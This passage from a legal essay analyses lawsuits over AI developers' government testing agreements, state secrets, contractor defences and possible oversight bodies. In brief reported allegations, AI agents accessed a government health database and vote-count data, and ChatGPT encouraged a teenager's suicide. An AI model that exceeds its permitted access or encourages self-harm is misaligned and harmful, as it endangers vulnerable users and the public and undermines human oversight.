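The defence works when officials approve the design itself. After an Osprey aircraft crashed, the Ninth Circuit upheld a ruling for Boeing and other contractors because the Navy had approved the specifications for the engines' dust-filtering system, according to Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit*. A developer could be in the same position if the Pentagon required in writing that a model answer certain requests, and its answers led to someone being hurt.

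In April 2026 the Supreme Court limited these defences further in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, employed a man who turned out to be a Taliban operative and blew himself up there in 2016, killing five people. The Army put most of the blame on Fluor for supervising him badly. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the bomb, sued under South Carolina law, and the lower courts rejected his claims because they arose from combat. Justice Thomas wrote for six justices that *Boyle* protects a contractor only if the government directed it to do the very thing that led to the suit. The ruling would also help Alder if its leaker had worked for a private testing contractor that ignored CAISI's security rules.

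Thomas pointed out that Congress can protect contractors by statute when it wants to, as it did for companies in the atomic weapons testing programme. No statute does this for AI developers that pass a CAISI test. Medical device makers can often defeat state claims over products that the Food and Drug Administration has approved, because a statute overrides state requirements. Dogwood has neither a statute nor an approval, and the White House's insistence that it doesn't grant permission undercuts any claim that it approved the model.

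The test could still help Dogwood persuade a jury that it had been careful, but the evidence would be hard to get. A 1951 Supreme Court decision protects federal employees who refuse to hand over files because their department has told them not to, and state judges generally can't enforce subpoenas against federal agencies. To get the evidence, Dogwood would have to ask the Commerce Department to release it and, if the department refused, challenge that decision in federal court.

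If the case had reached federal court, the outcome might depend on which circuit heard the subpoena dispute. The Ninth Circuit applies ordinary evidence rules to such requests. The Fourth Circuit, which covers CAISI's parent agency in Maryland, considers only whether the agency's refusal was arbitrary. In either circuit, the government could also claim the state secrets privilege.

The families might want the same file, because it could show that evaluators had warned Dogwood about the weakness. If nobody can get the file, the case should go ahead on Dogwood's own safety records. A judge shouldn't dismiss the case to protect Dogwood's secret defence, since a clean test result wouldn't be a complete defence even if everyone could read it. Judges in the Fourth Circuit would be less likely than those in the Ninth to examine whether the defence is complete.

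Dogwood would therefore probably lose the argument about government approval and face a trial or a settlement. It couldn't count on a quick appeal either. When detainees at an immigration centre in Colorado sued the private company that ran it, the company argued that the government had authorised its policies. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* reports that a contractor can't immediately appeal a ruling that denies it this kind of protection. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* also expects *Hencely* to expose contractors to more costly demands for evidence.

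The families could still lose on ordinary grounds. They would have to prove that better safeguards would have stopped the attack, and Dogwood would argue that the criminals could have used another model. Suing the government for a careless test would be even harder, unless CAISI had broken a specific rule for running the test.

Families have already sued AI developers over deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. Their law firm, Edelson, says it represents dozens of families in suicide, murder and injury cases against AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) lists negligence, strict product liability and wrongful death among the claims in a group of similar suits. Those accounts don't mention a defence based on government testing. The Raine case concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released three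 months before signing its first agreement with the US testing office.

### The three outcomes compared

| | Alder's leaked model | Birch's slower release | The families' suit against Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Court of Federal Claims, or district court for negligence | Federal district court | State court |
| Main claim | Breach of the testing agreement | Arbitrary treatment under the APA | Negligence and defective design |
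| First serious obstacle | Proving a binding promise | Proving a final decision | Getting evidence of the test from the agency |
| Likely result | Some money if there was a promise, perhaps by settlement | Dismissal | The approval defence fails, then trial or settlement |
| Fact that would change it | Whether the agreement limits who may hold the model and why | A written instruction not to release | A government specification that required the harmful feature |

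### The suit to freeze AI development

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026 (Nagle, 2026, *Just the Docs*, Just Security). They want the court to stop the companies from building or deploying anything more capable than their best current models, and to bar AI systems from directing AI research on their own. Like the families' case, the suit targets developers under state law, but it seeks to prevent future harm and doesn't depend on a government agreement.

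The nonprofits' only claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and, according to Nagle, cite incidents in which AI agents allegedly got into a government health database and state vote-count data. According to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026), they also rely on a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

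In federal court, the four groups would have trouble showing that a future catastrophe was certain enough to give them standing. California's courts don't apply the federal test. The state's Unfair Competition Law requires a private party to have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges, and in 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending staff time to counter the practice. The four groups could plausibly say they have done so.

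The remedy is a bigger problem. California judges can decline to issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to set complex economic policy, and a freeze on five companies' research seems a clear example. A narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents with a live internet connection, would be easier to justify and enforce. The companies might cite their work with CAISI to show that the government already supervises them. The law protects conduct that another law clearly permits, but a voluntary test is not a law.

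No court had ruled on the case by mid-November. State officials may have better prospects than the nonprofits, because they can sue under the same kind of law without having lost money. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that the motion was still pending in November. After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

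## What are the arguments for and against court review?

Almost nobody in the Anthropic litigation argued that judges should have no role. A group of 149 former federal and state judges told the D.C. Circuit that ordinary judicial review has no "national security" exception, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that filed their brief. They wrote that the courts' duty to keep officials within their powers "does not go away" when officials rely on national-security statutes, in a passage reprinted in Above the Law's *Former Judges Practically Begging D.C. Circuit To Do The Right Thing* (2026). Even Joel Thayer, whose D.C. Circuit brief supported the government, accepted that judges should review such decisions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion and upheld it.

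Supporters and critics of court review disagree about how closely judges should examine what officials tell them, and whether lawsuits are worth their costs if someone else could check the government instead.

### Can judges tell what is dangerous to reveal?

The law professor Robert Chesney, who supported the government in the AT&T surveillance case, called judges "institutionally ill-suited" to second-guess officials about how sensitive classified information is. He wrote this in a draft article attached to his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Robert M. Chesney in Support of Reversal* (2007). The usual explanation, which lawyers call the mosaic theory, is that an intelligence officer knows what an adversary has already learned, and so which harmless-looking fact would complete the picture, while a judge sees only one case.

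The state secrets privilege was decisive in a 1970s case in which 27 people and organisations sued the NSA and others over warrantless surveillance. One programme, SHAMROCK, had monitored international telegrams, and the trial judge thought enough about it was public for that part of the suit to continue. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in 1978. It reasoned that nobody had disclosed whose telegrams the NSA had read, and that a list of targets would show which channels the agency monitored and who it was interested in.

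The same thing could happen with AI testing. Suppose court papers show that CAISI stopped testing a model against one type of industrial controller on 4 March, and the manufacturer issued a software repair on 6 March. Each date looks harmless alone, but an attacker who saw both could infer that the model had found a flaw and that any controller without the repair still has it.

Judges may be better at this than Chesney feared, at least with practice. For *What Judges Say and Do in Deciding National Security Cases*, Trenga (2018) interviewed 31 federal judges, 14 of whom had handled state secrets claims. Trenga, a federal trial judge in Virginia, gave them a hypothetical case in which an engineer, Jane, loses her security clearance and her job, probably because of an estranged brother abroad. When she sues her employer to find out why, the government claims the state secrets privilege over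 everything she has asked for.

Some of the judges with the most experience of classified material were the most sceptical of officials' claims of secrecy. Several said that privilege claims narrow considerably when a judge pushes back, and one thought this happened half the time. Another said that officials often want to protect how they learned something, which may not matter to the case, so a summary can omit the method and keep the substance. Judges with little experience were more willing to accept a plausible statement from an official, and one called ordering disclosure a "scary notion".

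Trenga chose the judges himself without trying to make the group representative, and the judges may have described themselves as tougher than they are. Some experienced judges deferred heavily because they thought a disclosure could have effects that nobody can foresee from inside one lawsuit. Even so, if the government's claims often narrow under questioning, its opening claim is a poor guide to what needs protection.

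The interviews are less encouraging for developers than for citizens. Most of the judges would look harder at a constitutional claim than at a purely economic one. Some would also consider whether the plaintiff knew from the start that secrecy might hinder a lawsuit, as a company with a sensitive military contract would.

Chesney's draft suggested that Congress could keep some of these cases away from inexperienced judges by sending them to a secure court like the one that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance, perhaps with only the government's side present. He thought the argument for reform was strongest where someone accused the government of violating the Constitution, and weaker for a contract dispute between companies. Such a court might therefore hear a citizen's claim of AI surveillance, but probably not a developer's claim over an unpaid invoice.

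Chesney was later more specific about the ordinary courts. In *National Security, Litigation, and the State Secrets Privilege* (2009), he wrote that judges now routinely read disputed documents in private, despite the advice in *Reynolds*. How much they should defer to officials after reading them remained unsettled. A judge who owes officials the "utmost deference", as the Fourth Circuit put it in 2007, may in practice leave the decision to them. Chesney proposed appointing lawyers like Britain's special advocates from a pre-approved list. He thought a Senate bill from that period went too far because it might have given the parties' own lawyers access to the documents before the judge had ruled.

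A security clearance gives access to secrets, but it doesn't make an AI model's decisions understandable. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks describes secret military AI as one closed box inside another. The outer box is official secrecy, and the inner one is the model, whose decisions can be opaque even to the people who built it, according to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with her. A Lawfare review of the book lists courts and Congress among the usual checks that this combination affects.

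Suppose a judge reads every log of an air strike and learns that a model ranked one building first among 40 possible targets. The logs may not show why, but the legal question may be easier to answer. If a rule requires an officer to approve each target, the judge can ask who approved this one, when, and on what information. The model's opacity is also not a good reason to defer to officials, because they can't see how it works either.

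### How often do officials misuse secrecy?

Officials have misled judges before. The accident report in *Reynolds* is the usual example, though officials may not have lied about it. A clearer example, which Trenga also cites, is the 1944 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In 2011 the Justice Department admitted that the government's chief advocate had known of an intelligence report that undermined the reasons for the removal but had not told the Court.

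Two notorious cases from the 1940s and 1950s don't show how common the problem is, so researchers have tried counting. In 2005 the political scientists William Weaver and Robert Pallitto accused the Bush administration of using the state secrets privilege with "offhanded abandon". Chesney checked this against 89 published court opinions from 1954 to 2006. His draft gives these figures:

| Years | Published opinions on the privilege | Government requests to dismiss a case | Requests granted |
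|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–80 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| 1981–90 | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 26 | 13 | 12 |
| 2001–06 | 19 | 15 | 10 |

The table only partly supports Chesney's conclusion that the Bush administration had not used the privilege more often than its predecessors or in new ways. After 2000 the government asked judges to end a case about 2.5 times a year, up from 1.3 in the 1990s. But judges granted only two-thirds of the requests made after 2000, compared with 23 of 27 over the previous three decades.

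These are small numbers, and Chesney himself thought the question of frequency largely couldn't be settled. Published opinions leave out an unknown number of cases, and the government can claim the privilege only when somebody sues over something secret. Aftergood (2006) added in *Revisiting the State Secrets Privilege* that the two sides were partly counting different things, because they disagreed about what makes a dispute a state secrets case.

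Donohue (2010) searched more widely in *The Shadow of State Secrets* and found far more cases, with the government claiming the state secrets privilege in over 100 between 2001 and 2009. Over 50 lawsuits against telephone companies came from a single surveillance programme, so one controversy may explain a large share of the growth. Most relevant here, she found that government contractors were involved in disputes over broken contracts, patents, trade secrets, fraud and dismissed employees. In scores of other cases, litigants raised state secrets themselves, expecting the government to intervene.

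An AI developer could do the same. If a dismissed engineer sued over a safety complaint about a classified project, the company might say it couldn't answer without revealing secrets, and then wait for the government to intervene.

Cassman (2015), in *Keep It Secret, Keep It Safe*, assembled the largest set of cases, more than 300. He found many more secrecy claims after the September 2001 attacks, but when the government was a party, judges upheld and rejected them at about the same rates as before. Judges were more sceptical in disputes about unreasonable searches, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to challenge AI surveillance. In lawsuits between private parties, they mostly avoided ruling on secrecy.

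Cassman saw "no obvious abuse" in the data, though he thought the privilege often conflicts with basic democratic principles. His conclusion is fair given the data, but the data can't show whether the secrets were real, because judges may uphold a claim either because it is sound or because they didn't examine it. To find out, someone would have to compare the claims with the files after declassification, which seldom happens.

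The government answers that it checks its own use of the state secrets privilege under a 2009 Justice Department policy. The law professor Christina Wells doubted that this would be enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Law Review Papers on the State Secrets Privilege* (2010) quotes her as writing that "nothing in the policy compels administration cooperation with courts" after officials have claimed the privilege.

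Murphy (2025) argues in *The Chamber of Secrets* that in *Zubaydah* the Supreme Court effectively announced that judges would not review certain secrecy claims. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the majority thought officials might be unable to justify secrecy without revealing the secret, and so required less justification from them. Justice Gorsuch would have sent the case back for a judge to read the evidence in private.

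Murphy's reading seems too pessimistic about the lower courts. In 2025, three years after *Zubaydah*, Judge Xinis still refused to take the government's word in the Abrego Garcia case. But the problem Murphy identifies is real for suits over secret AI use, because any explanation in those cases might reveal the secret.

### Leverage, delay and cooperation

The Supreme Court barred spies from suing over their secret agreements with the government partly to prevent graymail, the threat of a lawsuit that would reveal secrets. A developer that knew which agency used its model, and for what, could try the same tactic, but its staff could go to prison for revealing classified information, and the lawsuit might expose its own documents.

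Officials also have leverage, because they can end a valid suit by claiming the state secrets privilege. If judges looked for a substitute for the secret evidence before dismissing a case, each side would have less leverage over the other.

Court review is sometimes slow, as its critics complain. The suits by Zoltek and Geospatial Technology Associates lasted a decade or more, but Anthropic had final rulings from both courts within seven months.

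Anthropic was challenging a recent decision, and officials had to hand over the record behind it. The plaintiffs in the slower cases had to reconstruct years of technical work from files that the government wanted to keep secret. The government also caused part of the delay in the Geospatial case by taking so long to decide whether to claim the privilege. A fixed deadline for that decision would speed up similar cases.

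The more serious worry for testing agreements is that developers will stop volunteering their models. A company lawyer might reasonably warn that if CAISI finds a weakness, its report could later help an injured family prove that the company knew about it. The lawyer might also fear that a rival would obtain the test results through a lawsuit.

These fears are about suits by outsiders. Allowing developers to sue should make cooperation safer, since a company has more reason to lend a model if it can sue over a leak. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2010) made a similar point to the Supreme Court in the A-12 aircraft case, arguing that if secrecy deprived contractors of their defences while the government pursued its own claims, the uncertainty would impair the supply of things the military needs.

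When the Pentagon and CAISI announced their new agreements in May 2026, both of Anthropic's lawsuits were under way and Judge Lin had already ruled against the government once. The lawsuits evidently didn't stop other companies from signing. Their signing is only weak evidence of confidence, because they had also just seen what could happen to a company that refused the Pentagon.

### When both sides prefer silence

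When a developer and an agency disagree, at least one of them has a reason to sue, but neither does when they agree to keep something secret, and the people who bear the risk may never find out. For example, OpenAI published its clause against domestic surveillance, but the company and the Pentagon could relax it in an unpublished amendment. An American whose data the Pentagon then analysed wouldn't know that the promise had changed, and probably couldn't enforce the original anyway.

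The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued, in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit, that existing law gives Americans too little protection against surveillance with AI and that its enforcement mechanisms are "weak and susceptible to abuse". They cited cases including *Clapper*, where the challengers lacked standing, and a 2021 ruling that ended Wikimedia's suit against the NSA because of state secrets. They argued that Anthropic's contractual limits mattered because the law had left a gap.

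That leaves a company's contract to set limits that a statute could set. Anthropic insisted on two limits, but another company might not insist on any, and customers and citizens have no say in the negotiation.

Some of the judges in Trenga's study worried that Jane's employer and the government might be "too cozy", and that the government might claim secrecy as a favour to the company. They would have asked how often the government claimed the privilege at a private company's request. A judge could ask the same question when an AI developer is the defendant.

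However, judges can't help with a secret that nobody suspects. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a secret shallow if outsiders know that officials are withholding something, and deep if they have no idea it exists. Most secrets lie somewhere in between, depending on how many people know about them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

The White House's framework for reviewing models is a shallow secret, because Protect Democracy knew enough to request it by name. An unannounced agreement between a developer and an intelligence agency would be a deep secret. FOIA and the courts both depend on someone knowing enough to file a request or a complaint. Pozen adds that strict disclosure rules may even lead officials to avoid those rules through deeper secrecy.

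He still thought judges could usefully defer more to a secrecy decision if several agencies had examined it, and less if a few like-minded officials had made it alone. The same idea could apply to other national-security decisions. It would have counted against the Pentagon in Anthropic's case, because the official negotiating the contract also wrote the risk assessment.

Pozen mainly proposes that officials disclose the general policy and withhold the details. The public would learn what kinds of things the government does, and under what legal authority, but not the names of sources or targets. *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010), a post by the National Security Archive, a group that works to get government records released, called this compromise "very troubling for freedom of information advocates". Officials could publish a vague summary and treat the matter as closed. But even a vague summary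 of an AI agreement would often give the public more information than it has now.

### Who else could do the checking?

If another body could review these disputes as well as a court, the risks of litigation would be harder to justify. That body would need access to the secret material, independence from the officials it checks, and some power to correct the problems it finds.

| Body | Access | Independence | Remedy |
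|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Broad in principle, but officials can stall | Depends on which party controls the committee | Publicity, funding limits, new law |
| Inspector general | Wide access to the agency's own files | Works inside the agency, and the President can dismiss them | Recommendations, referral to prosecutors |
| Government Accountability Office | Wide, with gaps for intelligence work | Strong, since it works for Congress | Recommendations |
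| Auditor under the White House Accord | The developer's safety controls | Weak, since it reports to the company's board | None for outsiders |
| Cleared arbitrator | Whatever the agreement and the clearance allow | Good if both sides choose the person | Binding award, up to an agreed limit |

Congress has the most power and uses it unevenly. Pozen favours sharing secrets with Congress when the public can't have them, because its members have different loyalties from the officials who keep the secrets. But a single member can't force an agency to answer, and Senator Warren was still asking for the Pentagon's AI agreements in July.

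Notifying a congressional committee doesn't guarantee a useful check either. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backed Anthropic, wrote in its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the power to exclude risky suppliers "deserves serious respect", but that Congress had also set rules for how officials must use it. Hegseth's notices to congressional committees left out the required discussion of alternatives, and the omission had legal consequences because Anthropic challenged it in court.

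Congress can occasionally compensate someone who has no enforceable claim. Either house may ask the Court of Federal Claims to report on whether the person deserves payment, and Congress can then vote to pay. This might help a developer in the position of Lloyd's estate, though few companies would rely on it.

Inspectors general can read files that no outside litigant would see, so they would be well placed to find out whether a CAISI evaluator had mishandled a model. But they have less protection from the people above them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. The defence secretary can also stop some investigations on national-security grounds, although he must explain why to Congress.

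The Government Accountability Office is better protected, because the President can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. It could examine every testing agreement at once and report whether agencies keep their promises, which no single lawsuit would do. But it can't sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence, and agencies are free to reject its recommendations.

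The White House Accord's promised auditors would examine the developer, so they are no substitute for a court in a dispute about the government's conduct. An auditor might find that a company's controls on dangerous capabilities had failed, but would have no right to see what the Pentagon did with the model.

Arbitrators with security clearances are the closest substitute for a judge. A 1996 statute allows federal agencies to agree to binding arbitration if the agreement sets a maximum award, but the head of the agency must first issue guidance in consultation with the Attorney General. An arbitrator with a technical background could understand a disputed test better than most judges. If the government refused to pay, the developer could ask a court to enforce the award, and the judge would usually need to see little more than the agreement and the award.

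Arbitration depends on the government's willingness to use it, since officials decide who gets a security clearance. An arbitrator chosen by OpenAI and the Pentagon would also have no reason to ask whether their agreement was bad for anyone else.

Most of these bodies work better when a court can enforce their decisions. Without a court, a developer couldn't enforce an award, and an agency that ignored a watchdog would face only criticism.

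### What the agreement itself can say

Developers and agencies could prevent much of the trouble when they write the agreement. Pozen's distinction between general policies and particular details suggests how.

**An unclassified term sheet** would be a public summary of the deal. For a testing agreement, it could state:

- who signed, with what authority, and for how long;
- which kinds of danger the tests cover;
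- who may hold the model, and when they must delete it;
- whether the agreement has a classified annex;
- that nothing in the annex permits a use the public terms forbid.

The last item matters most, because without it a secret exception in an annex could keep a court from enforcing a published ban on domestic surveillance. If the public terms included that promise, a judge could decide from them whether a use was allowed, though it might still be impossible to prove that the use took place. A public summary would also show that the government had acknowledged the agreement, making it harder for the government to invoke the Totten bar or refuse to confirm that any records exist.

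**A dispute clause** can limit how much secret information a dispute involves. An agreement might require senior officials and executives to meet within 10 days, send a technical question to a cleared expert, and go to arbitration after 30 days. It could also set a fixed payment for an event that is easy to prove. For example, the government might owe $5 million if access logs showed the model's files leaving the approved building, and nobody would need to discuss test results or estimate lost sales. The payment would need a limit, because officials generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided.

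The clause should also say what happens if the government withholds the evidence. After the A-12 case, the default is to leave the parties where they are, which is bad for a developer that has already handed over its model. The agreement could instead require the agency to delete its copy, or let the arbitrator assume the disputed fact in the developer's favour. It's uncertain whether a court would enforce the second option, since the government would argue that it penalises officials for protecting national security.

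**A publication date** in the agreement would address the public's interest in seeing it. The full text might become public 12 months after the model's release, except for passages that a named official certified in writing as still dangerous to publish. Each certificate would lapse after a year unless the official renewed it. Under Executive Order 13526, officials who can't choose an earlier date normally set declassification for 10 years after classification, when information about a model tested in 2026 will be mainly of historical interest. The clause would also help FOIA requesters, because a company could hardly claim that it expected permanent privacy for terms it had agreed to publish.

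Court review doesn't help if both the government and the developer want to keep an agreement secret, so Congress would have to require disclosure. One model is the law on international agreements, which requires the State Department to publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect, including some important ones that aren't legally binding. Classified agreements go to Congress instead. A similar rule for AI developers would cover memoranda of understanding as well as contracts, so officials couldn't avoid it by choosing a less formal document. Britain already publishes memoranda of understanding with AI developers.
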